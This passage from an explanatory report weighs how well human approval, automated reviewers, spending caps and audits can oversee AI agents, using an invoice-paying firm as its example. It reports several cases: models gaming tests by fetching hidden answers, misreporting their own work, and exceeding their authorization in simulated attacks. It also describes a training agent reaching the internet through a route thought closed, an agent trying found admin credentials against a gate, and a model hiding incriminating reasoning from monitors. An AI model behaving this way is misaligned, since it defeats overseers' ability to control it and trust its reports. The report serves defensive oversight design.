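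The researchers then randomly assigned about 400 people to use one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. The finished emails were about equally good with every version. The results suggest that a developer who chooses between assistants by user satisfaction could easily reject the more accurate one.

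A model can also pass an automatic check without doing the work. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, the model obtained the expected answer or details of the hidden tests instead of solving the problem.

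METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long skilled people take. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the more than twentyfold difference shows how far a performance measure can mislead when the scorer does not check how the model got its results. The invoice firm's figure of "9,900 invoices matched" could mislead in the same way if the agent itself decides what counts as a match.

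These were software tests in which no person approved anything, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because it drew on confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### An agent that explains its own work

When an approver doubts a payment and asks the agent about it, the answer may be less informative than it seems. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on human feedback can teach models to treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong. A model may then back down even when the person is mistaken, which looks the same to the approver as a real correction. If the approver asks "Are you sure this account is right?" and the agent apologizes and proposes another one, she still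 doesn't know which account belongs to the supplier.

In the research Mitchell and colleagues review, some agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, using a different source from the one requested or making up files. At the invoice firm, an agent that couldn't open a delivery note might report the delivery as confirmed. The controller would have to open the file herself to find out.

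Long explanations can be persuasive whether or not they are accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, June 2026). On British policy questions, the AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

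The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it produced. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

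The people in this study discussed politics or a charity with an AI that had instructions to persuade them. They weren't approving payments, and they had no company records to check its claims against. A controller who looks up a bank account number doesn't have to decide whether the agent's argument is convincing. The study is therefore evidence against one kind of review, in which the approver reads the agent's explanation and approves if it sounds right.

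The effect on people's views also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That would not help an approver much, because the bank sends the money as soon as she agrees.

### Agents that don't stop to ask

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and how it reported its work to users.

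Both failings weaken human approval. Output review suffers if the agent reports its work inaccurately, and an instruction to ask first is of little use if the agent carries on without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Other developers may face the same trade-off, because customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and a request for approval is also an obstacle.

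The public evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thin. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name them. Without published rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the model misreported its actions. OpenAI found the problem in testing and kept the model from customers, which counts in favor of its safeguards.

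OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and two tests of how well it stays within its authorization gave conflicting results. In one, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on other organizations' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning identified an action as outside the permitted scope, but the model took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden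 it.

The institute stressed that it had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation. Attacking software is also very different from paying invoices. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. A firm therefore can't use either figure to predict whether an agent will obey the firm's spending limits.

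On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI agent designed to work offline reached a public chatbot on the internet through a route its developers thought they had closed. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The people responsible were on the loop and had a working alarm, but the agent still had hours to act. If it had been able to send payments, it could have sent many in that time. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

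No approval step could have helped with that connection, because nobody had expected it and so nothing sent it to a person.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If an agent's reports are unreliable, its reasoning might reveal what went wrong. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use software to search this text for signs of misbehavior. For example, if an agent wrote that it could not verify an account but would mark it verified anyway, the software could stop the payment.

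OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought has become harder with GPT-6 Astra. The model has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from such tests and that it found no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

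Few controllers will read a model's chain of thought, so the direct effect on an accounts department is small. The indirect effect could be larger, because a firm that buys an agent relies on the developer to notice when the model misbehaves. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment other than reading its reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI detected the incidents and told METR about them. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

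In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra misbehaves less. But if the flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, and Astra writes less that is incriminating, the monitoring could be missing some misbehavior. An outside firm has no way to tell how much of the drop comes from each.

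### What a gate can do with an untrusted model

Defenders of human approval argue, with good reason, that an external check doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because the agent can only request a payment and the controller can refuse it.

Her decision doesn't have to depend on the agent's account either. She can compare the bank details with a record the agent can't edit, or phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. The fall in d from 0.9 to 0.2 assumes that she judges the payment mainly by what the agent shows her, and independent evidence makes her much less dependent on that. In this respect, an untrusted model is a reason to keep human approval and give the approver better information.

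The reply is also right that the alarming results come mostly from tests, many of which researchers designed to provoke bad behavior. None of the studies here measured how often an agent in an ordinary office produces errors fitted to its reviewer. If 20 of the invoice firm's 100 errors were fitted and 80 were accidents, 48 would get through, compared with 37 if all were accidents and 94 if all were fitted.

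There is some direct evidence that newer models are safer in office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, it was also significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorized transactions. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they concern the situation an accounts department faces, unlike the institute's simulated attacks. In current models, METR considers limited capability a bigger barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment. That judgment concerns catastrophes, so it offers little guidance on wrong payments, but it does count against treating every office agent as an adversary.

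The reply holds only for actions the gate covers and evidence the agent can't change. Suppose the agent needs approval to pay suppliers but can update their bank details without it. If it entered a wrong account number, the controller would check the payment against the firm's own records and find a match. The firm would have to require approval for changes to supplier records too, or let only another system make them.

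Human approval is much weaker for output review than for payments. The controller can check an account number against a bank record in seconds. When the agent's board report recommends dropping a supplier, no single record shows whether the advice is sound, and the report can influence the board without any software executing an action. The controller has to judge the argument itself, and training on human approval may be most effective at making arguments more convincing.

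## Ways to strengthen human approval or rely on it less

The controller at the invoice firm can check payments against the firm's own records of what it ordered and received. In the standard check, which accountants call a three-way match, the invoice, purchase order and delivery record should agree on the items, quantities and prices. The bank account should also match the one on file.

Showing the reviewer these records is a good first step. A firm can also require the reviewer to think before approving, test how many errors the reviewer catches, or add a second reviewer, which can be a person or a model. Spending caps and reversible actions limit the damage even when every reviewer is wrong.

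### Records the agent can't change

If the approval software takes these records from the firm's own systems instead of from the agent, it can check each invoice against them before anyone reviews it. Suppose 70 of the month's 100 wrong invoices don't match a record. The software holds all 70, so the controller only has to find the other 30. At a catch rate of 0.8 she misses six, compared with 20 when she had to find all 100. The remaining errors are probably harder to catch, such as a bill for consulting work that nobody did, so a catch rate of 0.5 and 15 wrong payments may be more realistic.

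Some evidence supports keeping the agent's own account away from whoever reviews its actions, although that evidence comes from an automated reviewer. Anthropic built a classifier that labels each action Claude Code proposes as acceptable or not. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The company feared that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of real unauthorized actions. The company doesn't say how much worse, and human reviewers may react differently.

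Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to files. Suppose an agent is about to build a program, and a malicious component of it would secretly read the private key the developer uses to log in to other computers. An ordinary approval request shows only the build command, which looks harmless. Their file system, YoloFS, instead prompts the developer to allow or deny access to the key, so she doesn't have to guess what the command will do.

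Independent records cost money to connect, and some purchases, such as legal advice, have no signed delivery record to check. The records can also be wrong. If a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's bank details last month, this month's invoice will match them. A phone call to the supplier on a number the firm already had would catch this if someone made it.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

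Better records don't help a reviewer who accepts the agent's proposal without looking at them. Researchers have tested interfaces, called cognitive forcing functions, that make it harder to accept a proposal this way.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people decide how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

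*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first may therefore make people more independent without making them more accurate. If the controller at the invoice firm decided first, she could catch a larger share of errors but also reject a larger share of correct invoices.

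The firm could solve part of this problem by showing her the invoice and the records and asking her to enter the amount and account number she would pay. Software would then compare her entries with the agent's proposal and hold the payment if they differed. She wouldn't have to notice the disagreement herself, and a colleague could settle it from the records. If this took two extra minutes per invoice, doing it for the 1,000 riskiest invoices each month would take about 33 hours and cost about $2,000. Doing it for all 10,000 would cost ten times as much.

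Mitchell and colleagues recommend several kinds of friction, including recording the reviewer's view first. At important moments, for example, the software could prompt the reviewer with "What assumption does this approval rest on?" A controller might answer that the new bank account belongs to the supplier, and realize that nobody has confirmed it. If the question appears on every invoice, she will probably paste in the same answer each time.

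They also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. These measures don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired. The firm could have its reviewers process 200 invoices a month by hand to preserve their skills. At eight minutes each, that takes about 27 hours and costs $1,600. The firm would also keep a few people who could run the process if the agent failed.

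Breaks and practice are sensible precautions, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them, and a firm can't assume they have raised its catch rate without measuring it.

### Planting known errors

Airport security has a well-established way to measure how often screeners catch weapons, called threat image projection. Software adds a fake picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterward whether they caught it. An accounts department can test its approvers the same way, by adding deliberately wrong invoices to the ones they review.

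Suppose the firm plants 60 errors over a month and the controller stops 45. Her measured catch rate is 75%, but because 60 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If she reviews all 10,000 invoices and 100 are wrong, the firm can expect to make about 25 wrong payments, though the true expected number could plausibly be from 16 to 37. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 290 planted errors.

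The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 planted errors were 20 duplicates, 20 wrong amounts and 20 changed bank accounts, and she caught all the duplicates, 19 of the wrong amounts and 6 of the changed accounts. She caught 75% overall but only 30% of the changed accounts, the kind of error most likely to involve fraud. The firm should record the rate for each type separately, even though 20 tests give only a rough estimate (here, 15–52%).

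The test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors the firm thought to plant. The firm should therefore base new planted errors on recent frauds and on mistakes that earlier reviews missed.

Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance, because they make errors less rare. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that most of the methods tested to stop people from missing rare targets failed, but short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped. The firm could try a ten-minute session like this at the start of a shift.

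Reviewing 60 planted invoices takes only three hours, but the payment software has to recognize them and refuse to pay any that the reviewer misses. The bigger problem may be the strain on the firm's relationship with its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may work toward the measure instead of the goal. A reviewer who fears missing a planted error can protect herself by rejecting anything slightly odd, so the firm should track wrong rejections too. It should respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

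### A second approver

The 4% of errors that get past two approvers who each miss 20% assumes that their misses are unrelated, which is seldom true. Let m be the share of errors that each approver misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

**share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

| Correlation between their misses | Wrong invoices out of 100 that get past both |
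|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

The correlation between approvers' misses rises when they read the same summary or share a false belief, as Citibank's three approvers did. A second approver can also make the first less careful. If each relies on the other and misses 40% of errors instead of 20%, 16 of 100 errors get past both when their misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, 28 get past, compared with 20 for one careful person working alone.

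A second review of every invoice costs the firm another $30,000 a month. In the best case it stops 16 more wrong payments, at $1,875 each. If the correlation between the two reviews is 0.5, it stops eight, at $3,750 each. A second review is therefore better suited to a few large transfers. The firm can lower the correlation by giving the two reviewers different jobs. One might confirm with the warehouse that the goods arrived while the other phones the supplier about the account, with each deciding before seeing the other's decision.

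### Automated reviewers

A model can also be the second reviewer, which avoids the problem of human fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default approver for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Under this "auto mode", the classifier allows acceptable actions and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

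The classifier works in two stages. A fast first filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter stopped. Anthropic published these results for both stages together:

| Test set | Acceptable actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 0.4% | not measured |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | not measured | 17% |
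| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | not measured | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from actions the agent really attempted. But 52 actions is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. An invoice agent's reviewer could similarly treat "pay everything outstanding" as permission to pay a bill the firm is disputing.

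The first filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of acceptable ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, though a finance department might choose differently. Nobody has tested whether the same rates would apply to the invoice firm. If they did, the first filter alone would hold about 840 correct invoices a month, and both stages together would hold about 40. Reviewing the extra 800 would cost about $2,400. The first filter alone would also hold about ten more wrong invoices, at a review cost of roughly $230 for each one. That would be worthwhile if those errors would typically cost thousands of dollars.

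OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, so it stopped to ask a person only three times instead of 720.

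The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this measures convenience. If some users clicked "approve" without reading, the reviewing agent was wrong to agree with them. Trębacz and colleagues say the feature offers no guarantees and should not count as protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

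Both companies tested their own products, and the results depend heavily on the cases they used. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which auto mode let through 81% of unauthorized actions. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But a firm's instructions to its agents may be just as ambiguous, so the firm would need to test an automated reviewer on its own cases, with the same kind of planted errors it uses to test human reviewers.

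### Why two reviewers can miss the same error

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They stopped only six, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

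Two models' errors may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models from different companies. Models grading other models' answers tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

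*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one test set, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For two models that are each wrong in 8% of cases, that would mean both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases instead of 0.64%.

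They also give a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, then:

**equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

The errors of ten smaller judges (five models, each with two prompts) had a correlation of 0.206, so the judges were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones. This number measures how much information their votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three leading models that agreed so often. Hossain and colleagues don't establish why the errors overlap, though shared training data is one possibility.

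A different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and ordinary language models made correlated errors when they graded work, so there was little to gain from passing doubtful cases from one to the other. The problem may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

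These studies cover quiz questions and grading, and nobody has measured the overlap for payments, but they are still a good reason not to count a second model as an independent check. If the agent reads a smudged 3 in an account number as an 8, another model looking at the same scan may well do the same. A simple program that compares the number with the supplier's record doesn't have this weakness and costs less to run.

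### Limits that need no judgment

Suppose the invoice firm lets its agent send no more than $20,000 a day to bank accounts it has never paid before, and someone compares the bank statement with the firm's records every five working days. If every approval is wrong, the most the firm can lose through new accounts before this check is:

**largest loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent**

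The maximum loss is $20,000 × 5 = $100,000, or $20,000 with a daily check. Without a cap, it could be everything in the account. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's error rate or the reviewer's catch rate, so it holds even if the controller is exhausted or the agent is deceiving her.

The firm has to set the cap where the agent can't change it, such as in the bank's own settings. The firm could also give the agent a separate account and put only one day's money into it. A cap doesn't stop small losses from adding up, though. A fraudster who takes $500 on each of 250 working days gets $125,000 without coming near the limit. Some legitimate bills will also exceed the cap, and if the firm raises the limit for anyone who asks, it is relying on an approver again.

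A list of approved payees limits where money can go. The risk then moves to adding a payee or changing an account, which happens far less often than paying an invoice, so a person can check each case properly. A delay of three working days before the first payment to a new account leaves time for that check, but it prevents a wrong payment only if someone uses it to phone the supplier and confirm the account.

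Narrow permissions limit what an agent can attempt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an agent that tried to clear a locked calendar through an administrator's function. A software gate blocked it seven times, although the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent then reported what it had done. The test was small, covering four coding agents, and was inconclusive under its own rules. Without a gate and with neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, so most runs needed no gate, but a firm can't tell in advance which runs will need one.

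Restrictions work best when they apply to an effect, however the agent produces it. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the rules on an agent's built-in tools didn't cover its shell commands, so an agent that wasn't allowed to delete a file with a built-in tool could still delete it from the shell. For the invoice firm, this means setting the limit at the bank account, where it covers every way the agent might send money.

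### Steps that someone can undo

Many actions don't need approval in advance if the firm can hold or reverse them. YoloFS stores an agent's file changes separately and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and go back to an earlier state, but it can't make its changes permanent.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of its task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

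The user now makes one decision with the results in front of her, instead of many decisions about commands she might not understand. She can still make a mistake. If the agent changed 400 files, she may accept them all after reading ten, so a firm should keep the old versions for a while after she accepts the new ones.

At the invoice firm, the agent can book invoices to accounts without asking, because an accountant can correct an entry until the month closes. It can also draft payments, but it needs approval to send money. It also needs approval to send a confidential file, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it says. YoloFS asks the user before an agent even reads a sensitive file, because a read can't be undone.

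### Before, during or after the action

Approval in advance, monitoring and later audit suit different actions.

| Action at the invoice firm | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a new bank account | Approval in advance | The money may be unrecoverable, and there are few such payments |
| Contract with a two-year commitment | Approval in advance | The firm may be bound as soon as the agent accepts |
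| Routine payments to known suppliers | Spending caps, monitoring and later audit | There are too many to approve well, and most errors are recoverable |
| Booking invoices to accounts | Later audit | An accountant can correct entries cheaply |
| Reading stored passwords | No access | The agent doesn't need them to do its work |

The person who monitors the agent may be in a meeting when an alert arrives, so the software should suspend the agent's payments first and ask her afterward whether to resume them. A false alarm then briefly delays payments. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* describes a similar combination of automatic controls and human approval. OpenAI keeps its own coding agents inside technical boundaries, lets low-risk actions proceed quickly, specifies when a person must approve an action, and keeps records for explaining what the agents did.

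An audit can reveal a pattern that no single approval would show. Suppose a new fault affects 1% of the payments that no person reviewed. If an auditor checks 300 of them at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is faulty (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If she recognizes only 80% of the faults she sees, her chance of finding at least one is still 91%. She needs more time per payment than an approver because she has to trace each one back to its order and delivery. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend comparing the agent's summaries with its raw logs, which would show whether it reports its work accurately.

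How often the firm audits matters as much as how many payments it examines. If the agent overpays known suppliers by $3,000 a day, the total may reach $60,000 over 20 working days before a monthly audit, while a weekly audit would limit it to $15,000. Suppliers would probably return most of the money. Even a daily audit may be too late to recover payments to strangers, so the firm should save its controller's attention for those.
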